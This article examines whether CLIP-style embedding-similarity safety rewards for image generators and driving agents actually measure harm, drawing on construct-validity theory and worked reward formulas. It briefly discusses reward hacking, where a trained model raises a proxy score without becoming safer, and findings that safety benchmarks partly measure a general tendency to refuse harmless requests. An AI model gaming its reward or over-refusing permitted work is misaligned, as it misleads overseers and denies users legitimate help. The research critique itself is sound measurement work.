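# Do Embedding-Similarity Rewards Measure Harm? The Validity of CLIP-Style Safety Scores

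## Similarity scores, rewards and construct validity

An embedding-similarity reward is a training signal that grades an image by how closely it matches a written description. A neural network turns the image and the description into lists of numbers, and a short calculation compares the lists to produce the grade. Developers use these grades to make AI systems safer. They train image generators to produce pictures that match descriptions of safe content, and driving agents to avoid camera views that match a sentence such as "the car is about to crash". The grade is meant to measure harm or danger, but it may instead measure something that usually accompanies them, such as bare skin or a crowded road. Psychologists have dealt with this kind of doubt since the 1950s, when they had to decide whether a questionnaire measured anxiety, and their methods also apply to image scores.

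### Embeddings and CLIP

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. A single number rarely means anything to a human reader, but the distances between embeddings do. For example, the embeddings of two photographs of dogs are closer to each other than either is to the embedding of a photograph of a bridge.

An image network and a text network trained separately produce lists of numbers that can't be compared directly. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs share one embedding space, so the distance between a picture and a sentence can be measured. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million images and their accompanying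 texts, which they collected from the public internet using 500,000 search queries, mostly common words and phrases from Wikipedia.

CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. A batch of N images and their N captions gives N × N possible pairs, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step compared 32,768 real pairs with more than a billion wrong ones. They had first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but web captions vary so much that it learned too slowly. Matching whole texts to whole images was far more efficient. This training teaches the encoders which texts tend to accompany which images on the web, but it doesn't teach them a definition of harm.

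CLIP classifies a picture by embedding it along with the names of the candidate classes, then picking the name whose embedding is nearest to the picture's. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard classifier, on the ImageNet photographs without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. A safety score works on the same principle, with descriptions of safe or dangerous scenes in place of class names.

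"Nearest" here refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Suppose that embeddings had only two entries and that an image had the embedding (3, 4). A caption with the embedding (4, 3) gives a numerator of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both embeddings have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A caption at (−4, 3) is at a right angle to the image and gets 0, and one at (−3, −4) points the opposite way and gets −1. Doubling the image's embedding to (6, 8) changes none of these results, because similarity depends only on direction. Similarity has no unit, and a score of 0.96 for "a car crash" does not mean that a crash is 96 percent likely or 96 percent as bad as it could be.

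### Rewards from a frozen encoder

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings and acts, and a reward function returns a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over time. For an image generator, the actions produce a picture and the reward is a score for that picture. The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score because it has no information about the score's purpose.

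Developers can write a reward function by hand, which is easy for a game with a score but nearly impossible for "kneel down" or "drive safely". They can also pay people to judge many examples and train a separate reward model on the judgements, which is expensive. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both methods by using CLIP without changing its weights. They described the goal in words, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and set the reward to the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of that description and of an image of the robot's current position.

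A simulated humanoid robot learned five of eight tasks this way, including kneeling and doing the splits, with a 100 percent success rate on each. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of trials and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One author judged success by eye, so these figures depend on a single rater. The quality of the reward also depended on how the scene was rendered. In a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the original line-drawing graphics and succeeded once Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures, presumably because these looked more like the images CLIP was trained on.

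The savings are even larger for safety work, because labelled examples of harmful images are expensive to collect and unpleasant to look at. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator to avoid nudity and other inappropriate content. Earlier methods needed unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures, or a reward model trained to tell safe images from unsafe ones. *SafeDiffusion-R1* instead used a frozen CLIP-style model and two short lists, one of safe descriptions and one of unsafe descriptions, to compute a direction in the embedding space that represents safety. Because the training uses no harm labels, the method depends on what similarity to those descriptions measures.

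### Constructs and the interpretation of scores

Harm is a construct, psychologists' term for a concept that we can't observe directly and have to infer from measurements. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which we can measure directly with a tape measure.

Even height requires some decisions, as Jacobs and Wallach (2019) show in *Measurement and Fairness*, an account of measurement theory for computer scientists. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and whether standing height is of any use for a person in a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach write the n-th reading of a person's height as

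$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where h is the true height and ε the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. If they lean one way, more data does not help. Both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, men more often and by more, and a million profiles would only reproduce the exaggeration with greater precision.

Measuring a construct adds a further gap, because the researcher has to pick an observable stand-in, such as income for social position, pupils' test results for their teacher's effectiveness, or arrests for crimes. This step is usually called operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the unfairness in computational systems arises at this step, when people treat the stand-in as if it were the construct.

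Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split the path from concept to score into more steps. A background concept is the loose set of meanings of a word like "demeaning". A systematized concept is an explicit definition that names what counts in observable terms, for example text that equates a social group with an animal or a disease. The instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for human raters, comes next and yields the measurements. They write that people in machine learning often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. A similarity reward makes that jump very easy. A developer has "harm" in mind and types a dozen captions, which serve as both definition and instrument. If a picture of self-harm then gets a good score, it is hard to know whether the developer left self-harm out of the concept or the encoder failed to recognise it.

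*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is the classic account of how to check a stand-in measure. It addresses the problem that there is no unquestionable standard for judging a personality test. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity, for example, may be no better than the test. The paper argues that researchers validate an inference from a test's scores rather than the test itself, and that support for an inference builds up from many sources. The same score can therefore justify some inferences and not others. A single correlation could support the modest inference that images with a certain score tend to be ones that moderators remove, but it is a much larger inference that the score measures harm.

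To show how evidence about a test builds up, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies then find that X correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The last result is as informative as the others because it counts against ambition. No single correlation establishes what a test measures, but a correlation can set a minimum on how much of the variation in its scores is irrelevant. If a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with such knowledge, then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant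 to creativity.

People may also come to trust a new measure over the judgements that first made it credible. They trusted mercury thermometers at first because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Later they trusted thermometers over touch, because the readings were more consistent and physics explained them. So disagreement with human labels does not by itself refute a similarity score. But the score then needs other evidence to support it, as the thermometer had, and Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the test.

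### Kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence for validity into several kinds and treat validity as a matter of degree. They begin with reliability, which is separate from validity and means that similar inputs give similar results. A bathroom scale that always shows 5 kilograms too much is reliable but inaccurate. A frozen encoder gives the same image the same score every time, but that score could also be consistently wrong.

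*Face validity* means that the results look plausible, as when an arithmetic test contains calculations and good pupils do well on it. It is a subjective, minimum requirement. *Content validity* means that the measure covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. An arithmetic test with only addition questions lacks content validity.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that researchers have already validated. A bathroom scale, for example, should agree with a doctor's scale. Agreement with a second bathroom scale of the same make is weaker evidence, since both may have the same faulty spring. Psychometricians use the term shared-method variance when two measures agree because of how they are built. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending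 and counts arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that count arrests, and the agreement would hide their shared weakness.

A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not respond unduly to constructs other than the one it is meant to measure. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread long-winded questions, the test partly measures reading. Scores for different constructs can legitimately correlate, because the constructs themselves can be related, but the scores should not be more closely related than the constructs are. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix of 1959 sets out the comparisons for convergent and discriminant validity in one table.

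*Predictive validity* means that the scores predict something outside the measure that should depend on the construct, as a school mathematics test should predict results in a later physics course. Jacobs and Wallach have a separate category for whether scores support known hypotheses about the construct, but concede that the distinction is not always clear. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the scores. For example, when US school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test results, some teachers began to teach to the test.

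Two further requirements matter for a score used as a safety reward. The first is measurement invariance, which means that equal amounts of the construct receive equal scores whichever group of people is involved. A mathematics question about cricket averages is harder for a child who has never seen cricket than for a child who has, even if both are equally good at mathematics. Jacobs and Wallach describe a more serious case from US health care, where programs chose patients for extra help by their expected costs. Black patients often had less access to care and so had cost less than white patients with the same needs, which meant that patients with equal scores were not necessarily equally healthy.

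The score must also remain valid when a system is trained to raise it. In Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching, a test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but was a poor measure if only the score improves. Reinforcement learning amounts to coaching on a very large scale, and it can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the true objective stagnates or gets worse. In *VLM-RM*, a plain-language account of the robot experiments, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) named robustness under this kind of training as the first major open question. They had seen behaviour that looked like reward hacking with small CLIP models, and it disappeared with larger ones. That is encouraging for kneeling, which a person can check at a glance, but harm is seldom so easy to check.

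### Psychometric tests of AI safety measures

Researchers now apply these methods to measures of AI safety, mostly for language models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford test suite that reports one overall score. They wanted to know whether any part of it measures a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets looked suitable, but nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of them, which left HarmBench, with 398 usable items and 81 models.

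A statistical model with one underlying ability predicted unseen answers clearly worse than a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. This suggests that more than one tendency lay behind the answers. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the language model has memorised it. Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability and found 13 items on which the two developers' models still differed. Scoring the three types of request separately reduced the 13 to one. But the comparison involved only 32 models, and separate scoring can hide real differences between developers, so the drop does not rule them out.

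Larger studies have had similar results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on some of these tests partly reflects a general tendency to refuse. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly.

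The closest precedent for CLIP itself is *What makes a good metric?* (2024), by Ross, Hall and colleagues. They examined CLIPScore, which uses CLIP similarity to grade how well a generated image fits its prompt, and three newer metrics. None of the four met all of the paper's criteria for validity. Harm is much further from what CLIP was trained on than the fit between image and text, which is very nearly its training task.

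### The claim as premises

Someone who says that an embedding-similarity score measures harm, and trains a model on it, relies on six premises:

1. The captions cover harm. Whatever they leave out, the score can register only by accident.
2. Similarity carries the captions' meaning. An image close to "a car about to crash" is close because of the impending crash, and not because it contains a car and a road.
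3. The score agrees with other measures of harm, including some that do not rest on CLIP or a similar model.
4. The score does not track something else, such as nudity in a medical picture or darkness in a street scene.
5. The score means the same for all groups of people, so that equally harmless pictures of different people receive equal scores.
6. The score keeps its meaning when a model is trained against it, on images that the model has produced because they score well.

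## How a safety reward is built from text and image embeddings

Developers have turned the similarity between images and texts into rewards in several ways, from a single comparison to formulas that combine dozens of them. They also interpret the result differently, for example as progress on a task, a safe speed or the probability that a picture is harmful. To keep the formulas short, we scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of an image embedding **x** and a text embedding **t** is **x** · **t**.

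### One goal sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues used the simplest version for their humanoid robot. If **g** is the embedding of "a humanoid robot kneeling", the reward is

$$R=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

They treat this number as a measure of how close the robot is to completing the task. To check this, they had people label images of the robot as showing the goal or not, then tested how well the reward separated the two groups. Driving researchers still start from the same formula, as in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026).

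An image embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove them with a method called goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene in its default state. For the robot this is just "a humanoid robot". The difference between the goal embedding **g** and the baseline embedding **b** should then represent kneeling and little else. The method finds the point **p** on the straight line through **b** and **g** that lies closest to the image embedding. It mixes **p** with the image embedding and scores the mixture by its distance from the goal:

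$$R=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\lambda\mathbf{p}+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{g}\|^2$$

The strength λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the formula gives the plain similarity, and at 1 only the position along the line counts. Suppose embeddings had three entries, with the baseline at (1, 0, 0), the goal at (0, 1, 0) and the third entry reflecting the lighting. A robot that kneels in strange light might have the embedding (0, 0.8, 0.6), which gives a plain similarity of 0.80. The closest point on the line is (0.1, 0.9, 0), so setting λ to 1 raises the reward to 0.99.

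Rocamonde and colleagues were not sure that the line captured everything relevant to a task, so they treated λ as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme. The method relies on a baseline that differs from the goal in only one respect. Such a baseline is easy to write for a kneeling robot but harder to write for danger, because a safe street and a dangerous one can differ in traffic, speed and weather at once.

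### Rival captions and a threshold

A plain similarity doesn't tell the agent when it has finished. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, wanted a reward of 1 for a completed goal and 0 for anything else. Their agents had to find and move objects in a simulated house, or open apps on a simulated Android phone. The method compares the image with the goal and with a list of rival goals, and converts the similarities into a probability:

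$$p=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}_k/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the goal and its rivals. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p exceeds a chosen threshold, and the attempt then ends. The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies small differences in similarity. For example, if the temperature is 0.01 and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.27 and 0.25 to two rivals, the probability of the goal is 95 percent.

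Baumli and colleagues read a reward of 1 as "goal achieved", but the probability only measures how well the image matches the goal compared with the other descriptions in the list. An image with similarities of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07 also gets 95 percent, even though it matches all three descriptions poorly. Adding a third rival with a similarity of 0.30 to the first image would cut that image's probability to 49 percent. Baumli and colleagues drew the rivals at random from goals achievable in the same environment, and kept them fixed during training so that the reward would not vary by chance.

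That list is sensible for a phone, which shows one app or another. The right alternatives to "the car is about to crash" are much less clear. If the only alternative were "an empty road", a busy but orderly street might count as an impending crash.

Agents also did better when the goal read "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" than when it read "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows and rarely give commands.

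### Safe captions minus danger captions

Driving has no single goal image. *VLM-RL* (2024), a method for training driving agents in simulation, contrasts the goal "Put carrot in bowl", which looks much the same every time, with "safe driving", which covers a vast range of scenes. LORD, an earlier driving method, describes what to avoid instead, because a collision is easier to put into words. Its reward is 1 − **x** · **n**, where **n** is the embedding of a sentence such as "two cars have collided". This reward gives the agent little guidance on what it should do. But *DriveMind* (2025) points out that a reward with only a positive sentence also has a weakness, because an unsafe scene may partly match the description and earn a reward.

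*VLM-RL* therefore combines the two in what it calls a contrasting language goal:

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}$$

Here **p** is the embedding of a positive sentence, such as "the road is clear with no car accidents", and **n** is the embedding of a negative one, such as "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The paper includes a theorem that an agent trained on this reward learns the desired behaviour and avoids the undesired one. But the theorem assumes that the embeddings accurately capture the meaning of the images and sentences, which is what a validity study has to test. Even under that assumption, the reward can rise when one of the similarities moves in the wrong direction. If the similarity to the clear road rises from 0.22 to 0.27 and the similarity to the collision rises from 0.20 to 0.23, the reward doubles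 from 0.01 to 0.02 even though the scene now looks more like a collision.

*VLM-RL* then rescales the reward to run from 0 to 1, setting every value of −0.03 or below to 0 and every value of 0 or above to 1. Its designers chose these limits by experiment. Because the two weights are equal, a value of 0 before rescaling means that the camera image is equally similar to the collision sentence and the clear-road sentence. An image can therefore receive the maximum reward without being closer to the clear-road sentence than to the collision sentence, and the reward varies only among images that are closer to the collision sentence.

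The designers then treat the result as a recommended speed. A score of 0.5 means that the car should drive at half its maximum speed, and a score of 0 means that it should stop. The reward falls as the actual speed moves further from this target. The program multiplies this speed term by three others, calculated from the vehicle's own data, which measure whether the car is in the middle of its lane, points along the road and holds its position steadily. According to *VLM-RL*, the extra terms are there because CLIP captures the broad content of a scene but often misses fine detail, and could mislead the agent if used alone.

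The prompt margin extends the contrast to several captions on each side. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, average the similarities within each group and subtract:

$$m=\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{s}_i-\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

The **s** vectors are embeddings of safe captions, and the **d** vectors are embeddings of danger captions. For a simulated racing car, there are four captions of each kind. One safe caption is "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and one danger caption is "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A positive margin means that the image is closer on average to the safe captions.

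Tetteh and Fleming do not use the margin directly as a reward. They convert it into a confidence value between 0 and 1,

$$\kappa=|2\sigma(100\,m)-1|$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The agent gets a bonus for similarity to the safe captions, multiplied by κ. A margin of 0.02 gives a κ of 0.76, but so does a margin of −0.02, because the formula drops the sign. Tetteh and Fleming say openly that κ measures the strength of the contrast and is not a probability of safety. This means that an image which clearly resembles the danger captions can earn nearly the same bonus as one which clearly resembles the safe captions. In the racing simulator this seldom mattered with the driver's-eye camera, where the margin was positive on 99 percent of steps, but negative margins were more common with other cameras.

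The danger captions affect training separately, through the penalty for collisions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets a limit on the expected cost of collisions, and the training algorithm raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds that limit. Tetteh and Fleming add the average similarity to the danger captions to this adjustment. Because the average covers a whole round of training, it doesn't show when the similarity rose, so the agent can't use it to anticipate a particular crash, even if the score for single images could predict one.

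*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) interprets the single-image score as a sign of danger. In one drive, the score falls from 0.636 with a barrel ahead to about 0.625 on a clear track, which the paper describes as visual danger followed by relief. The drive contained no collision, so it can't show whether the score rises before one.

An advantage of subtracting one group of captions from the other is that it removes what all eight caption embeddings share, as *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows in a short proof. Each embedding can be written as the average of all eight plus a remainder. The average enters the margin four times with a weight of plus one quarter and four times with minus one quarter, so it cancels. This shared part, which presumably includes the racing car and the track, has no direct effect on the margin. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the remainders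 represent danger, and in the paper's racing tests the margin still mainly followed resemblance to the captions' common scene.

### A harmful concept that corrects sampling

Image generators are a different case because they create the picture being scored. A diffusion model, the usual kind of generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. At any step it can predict the finished picture. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) uses these predictions to correct a picture while it is forming. ("SFW" stands for "safe for work".) The method doesn't retrain the generator, so its score is not strictly a reward, but the score is the same similarity measure, used for a closely related purpose.

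The user names a harmful concept, such as "violence and nudity". At each step CLIP embeds the predicted picture, and its similarity to the embedding **c** of the concept is the harm score:

$$p_h=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

If the score is below 0.23, generation continues as normal. Otherwise the program changes the predicted picture Î a little:

$$\hat I \;\rightarrow\; \hat I-\gamma\,\nabla\log p_h(\hat I)$$

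The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the picture that would raise the score fastest. The program moves the picture in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the strength γ, then continues to the next step. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues chose both the threshold and the strength (75) by looking at sample results.

They call p_h a "harmfulness density" and treat it as the probability that a picture is harmful. A probability density can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all possible pictures, whereas cosine similarity can be negative and has no fixed total. They argue that the total drops out of the gradient of the logarithm, and they report never seeing a negative value. This answers the mathematical objection, since the correction needs only a direction, but it doesn't show that a picture scoring 0.30 is more harmful than one scoring 0.25.

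The method lets users define harm for themselves, but the results then depend heavily on the words they choose. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues also tried the concepts from Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, which are all sexual. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 15.9 to 6.6 percent, but the share that a broader classifier flagged as inappropriate rose from 30.8 to 35.9 percent. The researchers suggest that the correction lowered the quality of some pictures and so made them more disturbing.

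### The steering reward of SafeDiffusion-R1

SafeDiffusion-R1 retrains the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that it no longer needs correcting. An ordinary reward for matching the prompt would be harmful, because a generator prompted for a nude picture would get the highest reward by producing one. Kumar and colleagues keep the matching reward but change the text the picture must match.

They begin with two lists of phrases, which they call anchors. The compact version has five safe anchors and three unsafe ones:

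| Safe anchors | Unsafe anchors |
|---|---|
| "a safe" | "explicit sexual content and nudity" |
| "a non-violent, non-sexual image" | "pornographic material" |
| "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" | "an image with naked people engaged in sexual acts" |
| "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons" | |
| "appropriate image" | |

The first phrase looks unfinished, and on its own it can also mean a steel box with a lock. A longer version adds everyday descriptions such as "a cute animal photo" and "a delicious food photograph" to the safe list, and more than 20 anatomical descriptions to the unsafe one. It isn't certain which lists produced the main results, because the paper's appendix names the compact lists, while Kumar and colleagues' model card, the description published with the model, names lists of 25 and 20 phrases.

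The text encoder of HPSv2, a CLIP-style model adapted to predict which generated pictures people prefer, embeds the anchors. If **a** is the average of the safe embeddings and **u** the average of the unsafe ones, the safety direction **v** is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{u}}{\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{u}\|}$$

Kumar and colleagues take this direction to encode the meaning of safety. They compute it once, before training, and never change it.

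The same direction serves to sort the prompts. If **z** is the embedding of a prompt, the program treats the prompt as unsafe when **z** · **v** is negative, and it then shifts the embedding towards safety and scales it back to length 1:

$$\mathbf{z}'=\frac{\mathbf{z}+0.5\,\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{z}+0.5\,\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The reward for a picture is **x** · **z**′ if the prompt is unsafe and **x** · **z** if it is safe. Kumar and colleagues chose the steering strength, 0.5, by trying several values. They describe **z**′ as a move towards the prompt's safe equivalent. If that description is right, the reward measures how well the picture matches what the user could acceptably have asked for. However, the paper's formula steers only unsafe prompts, while its pseudocode steers all of them, which would also pull the targets for harmless requests towards the safe anchors.

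The generator still receives the original prompt, as Kumar and colleagues stress on their project page. It should therefore learn to answer an unsafe request with a safe picture, without a prompt filter. The training prompts include about 1,900 requests for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless ones that test skills such as counting objects and placing them correctly.

Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In the main experiments the generator makes 16 pictures for each prompt. The program scores them and computes an advantage for each one:

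$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\delta}$$

Here r_k is the reward of picture k, r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the denoising steps behind a picture more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the updates small, the training objective stops increasing once a step's probability has changed by more than 0.01 percent in the direction the advantage favours. A separate penalty reduces drift from the generator's earlier behaviour.

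GRPO compares each picture's reward with the rewards of the other pictures generated for the same prompt, so the absolute size of the reward hardly matters. If all 16 pictures are explicit, the highest-scoring ones still get a positive advantage, and if all 16 are harmless, the lowest-scoring ones still get a negative one. The score therefore needs to rank the pictures for each prompt correctly.

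The formula for **z**′ shows what determines this ranking. For an unsafe prompt, the reward is

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{z}'=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{z}+0.5\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})}{\|\mathbf{z}+0.5\,\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The denominator is the same for every picture in the group, so only the numerator affects how the pictures rank. The first part of the numerator measures how well the picture matches the original, unsafe prompt, and it has twice the weight of the second. The second part, **x** · **v**, is a prompt margin, which is the picture's average similarity to the safe anchors minus its average similarity to the unsafe ones, divided by a constant. SafeDiffusion-R1 and the driving agents both rely on this kind of margin, so a flaw in it as a measure of harm would affect both.

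### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had only two entries and that the safety direction was **v** = (1, 0), so that the first entry says how safe something is. Let an unsafe prompt have the embedding **z** = (−0.6, 0.8). Its product with **v** is −0.6, which is negative, so the program steers it. Adding 0.5**v** gives (−0.1, 0.8), and scaling this to length 1 gives the new target, roughly (−0.12, 0.99). Now compare three pictures:

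| Picture | Embedding | Reward before steering | Reward after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the unsafe prompt | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Milder | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Safest | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Steering achieves its main purpose, since the milder picture now scores higher than the one that matches the unsafe prompt. But the picture furthest in the safe direction scores lowest. If these three pictures made up a whole group, the average reward would be 0.86, and the advantages would be about 0.07 for the unsafe picture, 1.19 for the milder one and −1.26 for the safest. Training would strongly encourage the milder picture, discourage the safest one, and very slightly encourage the unsafe one.

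This happens because the reward measures how closely a picture matches the steered target, which is an altered version of the unsafe request, rather than whether the picture is harmless. The target's first entry is −0.12, which is still on the unsafe side, so a picture exactly on the target would get the highest possible reward even though the program's own test would classify it as unsafe. Only a steering strength above 0.6 would move the target to the safe side, and the safest picture would then also score higher than the unsafe one.

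The example shows what the formula allows, and real embeddings may behave better. Kumar and colleagues report rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30 for harmless prompts and below 0.08 for explicit pictures scored against steered prompts, so explicit pictures do seem to score low in practice. An outside detector also found far less nudity in the trained generator's pictures. Preferring the milder picture to the safest one may even be reasonable, since it stays closer to the request, and a generator that answered every unsafe prompt with a harmless but unrelated picture would not be very useful. But the score combines safety with faithfulness to the prompt, so we can't tell from a high value how much of each a picture has.

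### Rewards from trained classifiers

The main alternative is to score the image with a classifier trained on images that people have labelled. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) does this for sexual content. Its classifier gives each generated image a "Neutral" score and a "Porn" score. The safety reward is a weighted sum of the two, with a positive weight on "Neutral" and a negative weight on "Porn", and it does not use a caption.

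The generator could pass the classifier by producing arbitrary harmless pictures, so Han and Li add a CLIP reward for keeping the acceptable content. A captioning program describes the picture, for example as "a nude woman with blond hair", and a filter deletes the sexual words. The reward increases with the picture's similarity to the remaining text and to "a photo of person wearing cloth". *ForceForget* also uses embedding similarity, but mainly to preserve content, and it scores safety separately.

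A trained classifier is also a proxy for harm, and this one was built to recognise pornography, so it is of little use for detecting violence or self-harm. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) combines a nudity detector with OpenAI's moderation service to cover more kinds of content. Such classifiers have the advantage that their labels define, at least roughly, what they should detect, and a developer can count their mistakes on labelled images held out from training. An embedding-similarity reward needs no labels for training, but a developer still needs them to measure its error rate.

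## What harmfulness is and how much of it a set of captions covers

To count a safety score's mistakes, a developer must first decide which images are harmful. This is difficult because developers of image generators and driving agents use "harm" and "danger" to mean at least three things: prohibited content, harm to people and physical hazard.

### Prohibited content, harm to people and physical hazard

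*Prohibited content* is whatever a policy forbids, such as nudity or gore. Someone who knows the policy can often recognise prohibited content by looking at the image. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared image-moderation models in *PolicyShiftGuard* and found that many did better on nudity and violence than on privacy, copyright or regulated goods. They think this is because nudity and violence are often recognisable from the image alone.

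*Harm to people* means that someone ends up worse off, for example because a picture humiliates them or incites others to attack them. The same photograph of a woman on a beach may be harmless in her own album but harm her on a stranger's website. The harm depends on whether she agreed, who sees the photograph and what text accompanies it.

*Physical hazard* is the chance of an injury that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a camera image shows a car 20 metres ahead. If the gap is closing at 2 metres per second, the driver has 10 seconds to react, but at 20 metres per second, only one. The image could look almost identical in both cases, because a single image shows the gap but not how fast it is closing.

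Researchers sometimes start with one of these meanings and measure another. The most widely used test of unsafe image generation is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, collected from real users. They define inappropriate images by their effect on viewers, as images that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. But they limit the test to "tangible acts" in seven categories, which is much closer to a list of prohibited content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They acknowledge that the categories are incomplete and that ideas of what is inappropriate vary between cultures and change over time.

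### What captions leave out and what they let in

A set of captions can misrepresent a concept in either or both of two ways. If H is the set of harms that belong to the concept and C is the set of things the captions describe, C can lack some members of H, which psychometricians call construct underrepresentation. C can also contain things outside H, which leads to construct-irrelevant variance.

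The table compares the seven I2P categories with two sets of descriptions, the compact anchor list of SafeDiffusion-R1 and the unsafe concept in Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion steers a generator away from a written description while the generator forms a picture. Schramowski and colleagues based the description of the unsafe concept on the content policies of existing image generators.

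| I2P category | SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe anchors | SafeDiffusion-R1, safe anchors | Safe Latent Diffusion, unsafe concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | None | None | "hate" |
| Harassment | None | None | "harassment" |
| Violence | None | "non-violent", "no gore", "no weapons" | "violence", "humiliation", "brutality", "weapons" |
| Self-harm | None | None | "suicide" |
| Sexual | All three | "non-sexual", "no nudity" | "sexual", "nudity" |
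| Shocking | None | "no gore" | "bodily fluids", "obscene gestures" |
| Illegal activity | None | None | "drug use", "theft", "vandalism" |

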